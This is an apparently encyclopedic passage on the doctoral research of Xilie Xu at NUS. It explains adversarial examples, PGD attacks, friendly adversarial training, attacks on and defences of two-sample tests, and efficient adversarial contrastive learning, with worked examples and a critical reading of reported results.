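# Xilie Xu: doctoral research on adversarial robustness at the National University of Singapore

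## Career, collaborators and the basic ideas of adversarial robustness

Xilie Xu is a machine learning researcher who earned a doctorate at the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2025 and then joined a trading firm. Xu's research concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a learning system performs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. In the classic case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had recognised the photograph gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Xu and a fairly stable group of co-authors studied such failures in image classifiers, statistical tests and language models, and looked for ways to train these systems to resist attacks.

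### Education and career

Xu studied computer science at Taishan College, part of Shandong University in Jinan, China, from 2017 to 2021. According to Xu's curriculum vitae, Lizhen Cui was Xu's undergraduate advisor, and the university gave Xu an award for an outstanding undergraduate thesis. In the summer of 2021, Xu interned for two months at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and worked on a patent for protecting models as intellectual property and keeping data private.

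In August 2021 Xu began a doctorate at the NUS School of Computing under Mohan Kankanhalli. The *Academic Service* page of Xu's website lists research awards from the school in 2022 and 2023 and a reviewing prize from the NeurIPS conference. At the ICML conference's TiFA workshop in July 2024, Xu's team, NUSafe, won a challenge in which entrants attacked models that take both images and text.

According to Xu's homepage, Xu began an internship at the firm Baiont Quant in June 2024, completed the doctorate in July 2025, and joined Baiont full-time in August 2025 as a quantitative researcher applying AI to financial data. The homepage still listed that job in January 2026.

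According to Hedgeweek's *Baiont Quant founder builds operating system for AI agents* (November 2026), Baiont is a Chinese hedge fund with about $4bn and about 70 employees, and its founder, Feng Ji, says nobody in its investment and research division came from traditional finance. It trades by machine learning "with no human intervention", according to Shen and Ranganathan's Reuters article *After DeepSeek, Chinese fund managers beat High-Flyer's path to AI*.

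### Collaborators and papers

Jingfeng Zhang co-wrote all ten conference and journal papers in the table below and shares first authorship with Xu on five of them. Zhang was a doctoral student at NUS from 2016 to 2020, worked until 2023 at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project of RIKEN, Japan's national research institute, and then became a lecturer at the University of Auckland. Masashi Sugiyama, who supervised Zhang at RIKEN, co-wrote the five papers with shared first authorship. Gang Niu, also of RIKEN, co-wrote two papers, the 2020 ICML paper and the paper on noisy labels.

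Feng Liu of the University of Melbourne, whose field includes hypothesis testing, co-wrote the paper on statistical tests and later both NeurIPS papers of 2023 and the AAAI paper of 2025. Keyi Kong of Shandong University shares first authorship with Xu on the two language model papers, PromptAttack and PerpCorrect. Kankanhalli co-wrote seven of the ten papers.

Xu was a third-year undergraduate when the preprint of the ICML 2020 paper came out in February 2020, and shared first authorship with Zhang, who was then finishing at NUS. Xu's curriculum vitae also lists the papers on noisy labels and data augmentation as undergraduate research, though journals published them later. The doctoral work at NUS therefore continued an existing collaboration.

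The titles and years in the table come from the *Xilie Xu* entry in DBLP, a computer science bibliography. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are the leading machine learning conferences, and AAAI is a general AI conference. Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), which appears twice, pre-trains a model on unlabelled data so that it gives similar representations to altered versions of the same input, including adversarial ones.

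| Venue and year | Paper | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 | *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* | Training on milder attacks |
| ICML 2022 | *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* | Attacks on statistical tests |
| Transactions on Machine Learning Research 2022 | *NoiLin* | Noisy labels in adversarial training |
| IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing 2023 | *Decision Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation for Adversarial Training* | Extra training data near the boundary between classes |
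| NeurIPS 2023 | *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* | Faster ACL |
| NeurIPS 2023 | *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* | ACL that carries over better to new tasks |
| ICLR 2024 | *AutoLoRa* | Robust fine-tuning |
| ICLR 2024 | *An LLM Can Fool Itself* | PromptAttack, an attack on language models |
| NeurIPS 2024 | *Perplexity-Aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* | PerpCorrect, a repair for mislabelled preferences |
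| AAAI 2025 | *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation Against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models* | Private fine-tuning of image generators |

Xu is the sole first author of only one paper, *AutoLoRa*. Xu shares first authorship on eight others and is third author on the data augmentation paper. The AAAI paper is the latest on Xu's own list and also won a best paper award at the CoLoRAI workshop in March 2025.

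### Stated aims

Xu's research statement groups the work under three aims. The first is to develop and fine-tune trustworthy foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The second is to evaluate and improve the robustness of AI applications, including statistical tools, language models and image generators. The third is to improve adversarial training, the standard defence, in the ordinary setting where every training example has a label.

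In *Towards Effective and Efficient Self-Supervised Robust Pre-Training*, a talk at a forum in Shanghai, Xu (2023) described a gap between the idealised environment in which developers build AI applications and the world in which they release them, where attackers alter inputs or poison training data and the data also drift. Xu added that adversarial training is hard to use in practice because it needs a large set of labelled data for each new task. Xu proposed building in robustness earlier, during pre-training on unlabelled data, so that a small labelled set would be enough afterwards.

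Three months later, in the NUS seminar *Towards Robust Foundation Models*, Xu (2023) said that a robust foundation model must adapt well to new tasks and withstand attack. Xu gave medical diagnosis and traffic sign recognition as examples of uses where failure would be dangerous. By the following spring, Xu's concern had moved to language models. In *Towards Effective and Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Model's Adversarial Robustness*, Xu (2024) pointed to chatbots for medical and legal work and argued that developers must test robustness before they deploy language models in such areas. Xu takes no position on wider AI risk or governance on the homepage or in these talks.

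### Adversarial examples and how an attacker finds them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would still judge it as before. In a well-known case from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence. They then added a faint pattern that looks like static. The result still looks like the same panda to a person, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

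Researchers need to put a number on "slightly" before they can run experiments. They usually set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value, such as a pixel. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), researchers who work with small colour images often set ε at 8/255, or about 0.03. The budget is a rough stand-in for human judgement. For example, it rules out turning a picture by a few degrees, because that would change many pixels a great deal, even though people would still recognise the picture. Text has no such convenient number. In the 2024 talk, Xu kept the same notation for sentences but used it to mean that the altered sentence must keep its meaning, which is much harder to check.

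Within the budget, the attacker wants the change that does most harm. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard method in a 2018 paper, looks for it in small steps. Write f for the model, y for the correct label and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ( f(xₜ), y ) ) ]

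For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓℓ shows how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings each pixel back within ε of its original value and within the range from 0 to 1. The attack usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image and repeats the step ten or twenty times. The attacker needs access to the model's internals to compute the gradient.

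Suppose an image has three pixels, and a toy classifier computes the score 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.9. It labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image shows a cat, and its pixel values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The budget is 0.1, the step size is 0.04, and for simplicity the attack starts from the image itself. To lower the score, PGD darkens the first and third pixels, which have positive weights, and brightens the second.

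| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| After step 1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| After step 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| After step 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The third step would have moved each pixel 0.12 from its start, so the projection cuts the change back to 0.10. That is still enough to change the model's output to "dog". Random noise of the same size would rarely do this, because only this one of the eight ways to move three pixels up or down by 0.1 changes the output.

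With three pixels the change has to be fairly large, but real images have many more values, and the small effects add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each had a weight of only 0.01, changing every value by 8/255 would shift the score by about 0.96, more than the whole attack in the toy case. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples this way, arguing that a model can have them simply because it adds up many small pieces of evidence, even if it is not strange or badly overfitted.

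### Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For example, the toy classifier might be tested on ten images, none with a pixel close to 0 or 1, whose scores lie this far on the correct side of zero: 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.3, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. The model gets nine right, so its standard accuracy is 90%. The full attack with a budget of 0.1 shifts any score by 0.9, and only five images are more than 0.9 on the correct side, so robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate, which counts only the inputs that the model first got right, is four out of nine, or 44%.

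Halving the budget from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the same model's robust accuracy to 70%. If the budget stays at 0.1 but PGD takes only one step, robust accuracy is 80%. A robust accuracy figure therefore means very little without the budget and the attack used to measure it, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

Weak attacks have made published defences look more robust than they were. PGD finds the exact worst case in the toy model because the score is a straight-line function of the pixels, but it can get stuck in a neural network. Some defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker, even though adversarial examples still existed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of those completely and one partially.

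Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 in response to this problem. It is a fixed set of four strong attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and one uses no gradients, so it still works when a defence makes gradients unreliable. An input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Researchers do not need to tune the attacks, so results from different papers are easier to compare. The measured accuracy is still an upper limit on the model's robustness, since a fifth attack might succeed where these four fail.

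### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train the model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Xu, following Madry and colleagues, writes this as a min-max problem, one optimisation inside another:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ ), where x̃ᵢ is the point within ε of xᵢ that maximises ℓ( f(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ )

The inner part is the attack. For each of the n training inputs xᵢ, it searches for the altered version x̃ᵢ on which the current model does worst. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the model to lower its average loss on those altered versions. In practice the two alternate. PGD alters a batch of images to attack the model, the training algorithm updates the model on the altered images, and PGD attacks the updated model with the next batch. For the cat in the toy example, the attack raises the logistic loss, a common measure of loss, from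 0.37 to 0.74, and training then tries to lower that higher loss.

Each PGD step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with ten-step PGD takes roughly eleven times as much computation as normal training.

Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy. Madry and colleagues trained a large network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and got 95.2% standard accuracy but only 3.5% robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 45.8% and lowered standard accuracy to 87.3%. The toy model suggests one reason. Suppose that a pixel is on average 0.05 brighter in images of cats than in images of dogs. This difference helps to classify unaltered images, so an ordinary model will use it. An attacker who can change the pixel by 0.1 can more than reverse the difference,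 so a model trained against the attacker learns to give the pixel little weight, which makes it less accurate on unaltered images.

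## Training on milder attacks, and attacking statistical tests

Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. In Xu's first published paper, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argued that part of this loss comes from training on attacks that are stronger than necessary. They proposed friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples.

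### Cross-over mixture

In adversarial training, PGD normally takes a fixed number of steps, even if the model has already made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues illustrated the result with two classes of points on a plane. The altered points keep moving after they cross the boundary between the classes, and from about the sixth of ten steps they lie among the unaltered points of the other class. The researchers call this cross-over mixture.

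Training on the full attack is hard, as the toy cat-and-dog classifier described earlier shows. The attack lowers a cat's score by 0.9, so a cat that scores 0.2 ends at −0.7, where many ordinary dogs score. The model then has to learn to answer "cat" for the attacked cat and "dog" for the real dogs with similar scores.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the problem in real networks by training an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer and plotting the output of a late layer in two dimensions. Unaltered images formed two separate clusters. Images altered by twenty-step PGD were heavily mixed, while those altered by the milder attack were much less mixed. A larger network gave similar plots for deer, horses and trucks. The plots are good evidence that mixing happens, but they don't show how much it reduces accuracy.

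### The friendly objective and early-stopped PGD

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the altered image with the highest loss. Friendly adversarial training looks for

x̃ᵢ = the point within ε of xᵢ that minimises ℓ( f(x̃), yᵢ ), subject to ℓ( f(x̃), yᵢ ) − min over y of ℓ( f(x̃), y ) ≥ ρ

The condition requires the loss for the correct label to exceed the loss for the label the model prefers by at least ρ, a small margin, so the model has to be wrong with some confidence. Among the images that meet this condition, the method picks the least harmful, meaning the one with the lowest loss. If PGD finds no image within the budget that fools the model, training uses the most harmful one it found, as before.

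Solving this exactly would be difficult, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it by stopping PGD early. A setting called τ (tau) fixes how many more steps PGD takes after the model's first mistake. Suppose PGD may take up to ten steps and the model makes its first mistake after step 4. With τ = 0, training uses the image from step 4. With τ = 2, it uses the image from step 6. With τ = 10, PGD takes all ten steps, which is ordinary adversarial training. The main experiments used a step size of 0.007, so four steps can move a pixel by at most 0.028, slightly less than the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), while six steps can reach that limit.

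Stopping early also saves computation, since the attack in this example needs four or six gradient calculations instead of ten. The saving shrinks as training goes on, because a more robust model takes more steps to fool. The attacks therefore get stronger without anyone scheduling it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to curriculum learning, in which a model starts on easy examples and moves on to harder ones. In the main runs, they also raised τ by hand at set points in training.

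The most direct evidence for the idea comes from an experiment with every value of τ from 0 to 10 on two smaller networks. Standard accuracy fell as τ rose. Robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off at about τ = 2, so the later steps of the attack lowered standard accuracy and added almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training practically failed when the budget used in training went above about 0.06. Friendly training still worked at larger budgets, although with τ = 3 it too got worse above 0.09.

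Zhang and colleagues also gave theoretical support for their method by proving an upper limit on a model's error rate under attack. The limit is the loss on unaltered images plus, roughly, the loss on friendly adversarial examples. The basic version of the method trains only on the friendly adversarial examples.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results for large networks. PGD-20 is PGD with twenty steps, and every test used a budget of about 8/255, even where training used a larger one. TRADES, a 2019 method from another group, trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty whenever an attack changes the model's predictions. A larger β means a heavier penalty. The TRADES results come from a slightly deeper network and different test settings, so they are comparable only with each other.

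| Training method | Standard accuracy | PGD-20 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Friendly training, budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| Friendly training, budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| Friendly TRADES, budget 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% |
| Friendly TRADES, budget 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% |

Friendly adversarial training raised standard accuracy by two points over standard adversarial training, far more than the variation between its five runs (0.22 points). It raised robust accuracy by only 0.33 points, less than the variation between runs (0.41 points), and the baseline was a single figure from another paper. Friendly training therefore recovered some accuracy without a measurable loss of robustness, but there is no good evidence that it made the model more robust at this budget.

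The comparison with TRADES is less favourable, because neither friendly version beat it on both measures. At the usual budget, the friendly version gained 1.7 points of standard accuracy and lost 0.6 points of robust accuracy. With the larger training budget, it gained 0.5 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.5 points of standard accuracy. MART, another training method that Zhang and colleagues modified, showed a similar trade-off. Its standard accuracy rose from 83.62% to 86.40%, but its robust accuracy under an attack with a different loss fell from 53.67% to 52.28%.

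The best friendly model in the table had a standard accuracy about six points below the 95.2% that Madry and colleagues' ordinary network reached on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues compared their models with other robust models, and they went too far in concluding that "adversarial robustness can indeed be achieved without compromising the natural generalization", by which they meant standard accuracy.

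The accuracy gap has persisted. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a related design. The robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered images. The smallest gap was 0.11 points, but that model was compared with a network of a related design. Among the 41 models compared with a network of the same design, the smallest gap was 2.18 points.

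### The RobustBench results

PGD-20 is a fairly weak test by current standards. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and lowers a score if someone finds a better attack. It lists the friendly model at 84.52% standard accuracy and 53.51% robust accuracy, and TRADES at 84.92% and 53.08%, so the friendly model is about 0.4 points less accurate and 0.4 points more robust. Judging by its standard accuracy, the friendly entry is probably the TRADES version with the larger training budget. If so, its robust accuracy is about 3.6 points lower on the leaderboard than under PGD-20. Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues, who developed early stopping independently in the same year, have an entry with 86.84% standard accuracy and 50.72% robust accuracy.

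The friendly model now ranks 61st of the 75 defended models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 collection. A 2024 model by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, with 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from larger networks and training on millions of synthetic images, neither of which the friendly model used.

As of May 2026, the collection had no entries from 2025 or 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked Bartoldson's model first. Bunzel instead names MeanSparse, a 2024 model, as the most robust, at 75.28%. Croce and colleagues list MeanSparse at 73.10%, probably because they count a stronger attack than AutoAttack alone.

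Research has continued outside the leaderboard. One leading method trains classifiers on synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal representations to guide the classifier. The paper reports higher standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets.

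### NoiLIn

In *NoiLIn* (2022), much the same group tried another response to cross-over mixture, deliberately mislabeling some training images. If altered cats lie among the dogs, it may help not to label them all as cats. NoiLIn changes a random share of the labels in each pass through the training data. It raises the share when robust overfitting begins, that is, when robust accuracy on new images starts to fall while the model still improves on its training images. The paper reported that this reduced robust overfitting and improved several existing training methods. Wrong labels normally harm a model, but here they may keep it from becoming too confident about images near the boundary.

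### Two-sample tests and maximum mean discrepancy

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied the same ideas from classifiers to statistics. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. For example, a physicist might use one to find out whether particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons leave different measurements from collisions that don't. Non-parametric tests do this without assuming that the data follow a bell curve or any other known shape. Scientists tend to trust these tests as basic tools, and few researchers had asked whether someone could deliberately fool the tests.

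The attacker in the paper wants the test to miss a real difference, so the relevant measure is test power, the probability that the test detects such a difference.

Several of these tests use a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It depends on a kernel k(x, y), a function that gives a high number when x and y are similar and a low number when they are not. For two samples of n items each, the usual estimate is

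MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ over i ≠ j of [ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ) ]

The first two terms measure similarity within each sample, and the last two measure similarity between the samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, items are as similar across samples as within them, so the estimate is close to zero.

With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²), the estimate is 0.72 when the first sample is 0 and 1 and the second is 3 and 4. Moving the second sample one unit closer, to 2 and 3, lowers the estimate to 0.37.

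To check whether an estimate is large enough to matter, the test shuffles the items between the two samples many times and recalculates the estimate each time. At the usual 5% significance level, the test reports a difference if the original estimate is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

A large MMD is less convincing if it varies a lot from sample to sample. Researchers therefore choose the kernel to maximise the test criterion,

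F = MMD² / σ

where σ measures how much the estimate varies when the two distributions really differ. With enough data, a higher F means higher power. One strong test of this kind, MMD-D, uses a deep kernel, which passes the data through a neural network before comparing them.

### The ensemble attack

An attacker can weaken a test by lowering F, the criterion that researchers raise to improve it. Xu and colleagues do this with PGD, changing every item in the second sample within a budget ε and leaving the first sample unchanged. Because F depends on all the items at once, the attack adjusts them together.

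An attack on one test may leave others working, so the ensemble attack lowers a weighted sum of six tests' criteria. Two of the tests use MMD, one with a simple kernel and one with a deep kernel. Two train a classifier to tell the samples apart. The other two compare average kernel values at a few chosen points or frequencies.

The experiments used five datasets. Blob and HDGM are simulated clusters of points, in two and ten dimensions respectively, and Higgs contains four measurements from each particle collision. The MNIST tests compared real handwritten digits with computer-generated ones, and the CIFAR-10 tests compared images of cats with images of dogs. Xu and colleagues also combined the six tests, counting a difference as detected if any of them found it. Without an attack, the combined power was 1.000 on all five datasets. Under attack, it fell to 0.213 on MNIST and 0.429 on CIFAR-10,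 although the altered images looked almost the same as the originals.

Even 0.213 may overstate how well the combined test performed on MNIST. Each of the six tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If their errors were independent, at least one test would raise a false alarm about 26% of the time when there was no difference to find. The errors are not independent, because all six tests use the same data, but the combined test may still have done little better than chance.

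The paper also derives a theoretical minimum for a test's power and shows that this minimum falls as the budget or the number of dimensions grows. A lower minimum doesn't prove that the power itself falls, so the paper's main evidence comes from its experiments.

These results assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the tests, including the trained kernels. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues also tried a weaker attacker who knew which kinds of test to expect but had to train substitute copies. Against this attacker, the combined power fell only to 0.751, although some individual tests still failed almost completely. The attacker must also be able to change every item in one of the samples, and Xu and colleagues leave attacks on fewer items to future work.

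A security system is a more plausible target for this kind of attack than a physics experiment, which few people could attack this way. Researchers have used two-sample tests to detect adversarial examples aimed at classifiers, so an attacker trying to fool a classifier protected by such a test would have a reason to fool the test too.

### The defended test, MMD-RoD

The defence applies adversarial training to the deep kernel. With S_P and S_Q as the two samples and θ as the kernel's settings, it solves

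maximise over θ: min over S̃_Q within ε of S_Q: F( S_P, S̃_Q; k_θ )

The inner part is the attack, which alters the second sample to make F as small as possible. The outer part then adjusts the kernel to make F larger on the altered sample. Xu and colleagues call the result MMD-RoD. It differs from MMD-D only in its training, so MMD-D is the natural comparison. Without an attack, MMD-D had a power of 1.000 on every dataset.

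| Dataset | MMD-D, attacked | MMD-RoD, attacked | MMD-RoD, not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 0.131 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| HDGM | 0.259 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Higgs | 0.027 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| MNIST | 0.087 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.187 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

On the two image datasets, the defence worked very well and did not reduce test power on unaltered data. However, the attack had to lower the criteria of seven tests at once, so an attack aimed only at MMD-RoD might have done more damage.

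The defence did poorly on the other three datasets. It was worse than no defence on HDGM, and the defended test lost much of its power on both HDGM and Higgs even without an attack. Xu and colleagues suggested that cross-over mixture caused this loss of power, because they had trained the kernel on the most harmful samples they could find. They proposed using milder attacks, as in friendly training, but did not test this.

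They attribute the weakness under attack to a shortage of training data. This is hard to reconcile with the sample sizes, because they trained on 3,000 items per sample for HDGM and 5,000 for Higgs but only 500 for each image dataset. The explanation could still be right if the differences in HDGM and Higgs are subtler and take more data to learn.

The paper gives no reason for the failure on Blob. The attack budget may have been too large. The points in each cluster have a standard deviation of about 0.17 in each direction, and the two distributions differ only in how the two coordinates vary together. An attacker who can move every point by 0.05 may be able to remove so much of that difference that no kernel could detect it reliably.

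In a later paper on data corruption, from 2024, Antonin Schrab and Ilmun Kim assumed that an attacker can replace a limited number of items with anything, instead of changing every item slightly. They built kernel tests that control the false alarm rate in that setting, and proved that the tests still detect large enough differences.

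## Robust pre-training and fine-tuning of image models

In two 2023 NeurIPS papers, Xu and co-authors pursued Xu's plan to make models robust during pre-training. *AutoLoRa* deals with the next step, fine-tuning, which means training a pre-trained model further on a smaller labelled set. A later paper uses a similar min-max method to protect privacy.

### Contrastive learning and its adversarial form

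Contrastive learning trains a model on images without labels. It starts by making two random variants, or views, of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The model turns each view into a list of numbers, called a representation. Training makes the representations of two views of the same image more alike and those of different images less alike. For view i of an image whose other view is j, the loss is

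ℓ_CL = −log [ exp( sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t ) / Σ over every other view z in the batch of exp( sim(zᵢ, z)/t ) ]

where zᵢ is the representation of view i and sim is a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The temperature t sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

In a batch of two images, each view is compared with its partner and with the two views of the other image. If t is 0.1, the similarity to the partner is 0.8, and the other two similarities are both 0.6, then the loss is 0.24.

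Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) adds an attack. PGD changes both views within the budget to raise the loss. If it lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.5 and raises the other two to 0.7, the loss becomes 2.76. The model then trains on the attacked pair and the original pair together:

ℓ_ACL = [ max over x̃ᵢ, x̃ⱼ within ε of xᵢ, xⱼ of ℓ_CL(x̃ᵢ, x̃ⱼ) ] + ℓ_CL(xᵢ, xⱼ)

*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this approach by linking a low adversarial contrastive loss to robustness on later labelled tasks. It uses the link differently, to train a separate network that processes images before they reach an unchanged pre-trained model.

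ACL is slow because it computes a new attack on every image in each pass through the data. The usual CIFAR-10 set-up uses five PGD steps per image in each of 1,000 passes. In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a training time of 42.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.2 hours for ordinary adversarial training with labels. For ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs, they estimated 650.2 hours on four processors, or about 27 days.

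### Robustness-aware coreset selection

Their solution is to train mostly on a coreset, a small subset chosen to be as useful as possible. Earlier selection methods needed labels, which ACL does not have. Xu and colleagues therefore used a measure called representational divergence:

ℓ_RD(x) = max over x̃ within ε of x of d( h(x̃), h(x) )

Here h(x) is the model's output for image x, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. A low divergence means no attack within the budget can move the output far. The best coreset leaves the model with the lowest total divergence on a separate validation set.

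Training a model on every possible subset to find the best one is infeasible, so the method builds the coreset greedily, one batch at a time. It first calculates the gradient of the ACL loss for each batch of 512 images, then the gradient of the divergence on the validation set. It picks the batch whose loss gradient has the largest dot product with the divergence gradient. Training on that batch should reduce the divergence most. The method takes one training step on a copy of the model, recalculates the divergence gradient and picks the next batch.

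Suppose a model has only two weights and its divergence gradient is (1, 2). Batch A has the gradient (2, 0) and batch B has (1, 1). Their dot products with the divergence gradient are 2 and 3, so the method picks B. With a step size of 0.1, training on B should lower the divergence by about 0.3.

Greedy choices can add up to a poor subset. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on how poor, assuming that the gradients of both losses, and the rates at which those gradients change, stay below fixed bounds. The proof adds a constant σ to the score for each selected image, so that adding an image always raises the score. If G is minus the total divergence after one training step and the coreset has n images, then

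G(greedy) ≥ G(best) − ( G(best) + nσ ) · e^(−1/(2σ−1))

This guarantee is very loose. The constant σ is always greater than 1, and even if it were only just above 1, the guarantee would allow a coreset of 2,500 images to have a total divergence of 920 plus 0.63 times that of the best coreset. In practice σ grows with the number of images, which loosens it further. The guarantee also covers only a single training step, so the case for the method depends on its experiments.

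On CIFAR-10, using a coreset of one fifth of the images cut the training time from 42.8 to 13.0 hours. Xu and colleagues then froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on top of it (linear fine-tuning). Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.21%, compared with 39.19% for the full set and 29.87% for a randomly chosen fifth of the images. Robust accuracy can drop further with smaller coresets. On STL-10, another set of small images, a 5% coreset lowered the robust accuracy of DynACL, an improved version of ACL, from 46.51% to 37.01%.

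The ImageNet-1K run used a 5% coreset of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The table shows how well the models then did on CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning here means adversarially training the whole model.

| Pre-training | Hours | Standard accuracy, linear | Robust accuracy, linear | Standard accuracy, full | Robust accuracy, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive learning | 147.4 | 84.36% | 0.01% | 86.63% | 49.71% |
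| ACL, random 5% | 94.3 | 68.75% | 15.89% | 84.75% | 50.12% |
| ACL, coreset of 5% | 111.8 | 70.02% | 22.45% | 85.23% | 52.21% |

After linear fine-tuning, the coreset model was much more robust than the other two, but its standard accuracy was 14 points below that of standard contrastive learning. Full fine-tuning reduced the coreset model's lead in robust accuracy over standard contrastive learning to 2.5 points. Robust pre-training therefore helps most when a developer cannot retrain the whole model adversarially.

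Xu and colleagues never ran ACL on the full ImageNet set, so these results don't show how much robustness the model lost by training on a coreset. The model was also trained on more than 5% of the images, because training began with a warm-up on all of them. The paper lists 200 warm-up passes in a run of 200, which would leave none for the coreset, so the warm-up was probably 20 passes. At the estimated speed, 20 full passes would take 65 hours and 180 passes over 5% of the data would take 29, for a total of 94 hours, which matches the 94.3 hours for random selection. If so, the warm-up took more than half of the 111.8-hour run, and choosing the coreset took about 17 hours.

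The coreset method tends to choose images in which the subject is hard to tell from a complex background. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) approached the same problem by keeping the easiest images, those for which small input changes had the least effect on the loss during training. They reported up to 7% higher adversarial accuracy than with other coreset methods under standard training, and up to 5% higher under TRADES. They trained with labels and measured difficulty differently, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

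Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained on all the images but made only ten passes through them, using 16 crops of each image and a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. On CIFAR-10, this took 97 minutes and reached 33.34% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, while their adversarial version of ordinary contrastive learning took 934 minutes and reached 16.81%. That baseline is weak, however. Xu's coreset model, with the same type of network, reached 37.21% under AutoAttack, a harder test, so the faster method may lose some robustness.

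Most of this evidence comes from small images, and *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) criticizes research on contrastive learning in general for the same limitation. Xu's ImageNet run used far more images than CIFAR-10 has, but at the same low resolution.

### Adversarial invariant regularization

*Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the second NeurIPS paper, tries to make ACL more accurate. It starts from a simple causal model in which two independent factors, content and style, produce each image. Content is what the image shows, and style includes colour and framing. Only content determines the label, so a good representation should stay the same when the style changes. Cropping or recolouring an image counts as an intervention on its style.

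Earlier work by Jovana Mitrovic and colleagues had applied this idea to ordinary contrastive learning. ACL adds a step to the causal picture, because PGD turns the image into an adversarial image before the model learns from it. Adversarial invariant regularization (AIR) adds a penalty if style affects that step:

AIR = Σ over images x in the batch of pᵢ(x) · log( pᵢ(x) / pⱼ(x) )

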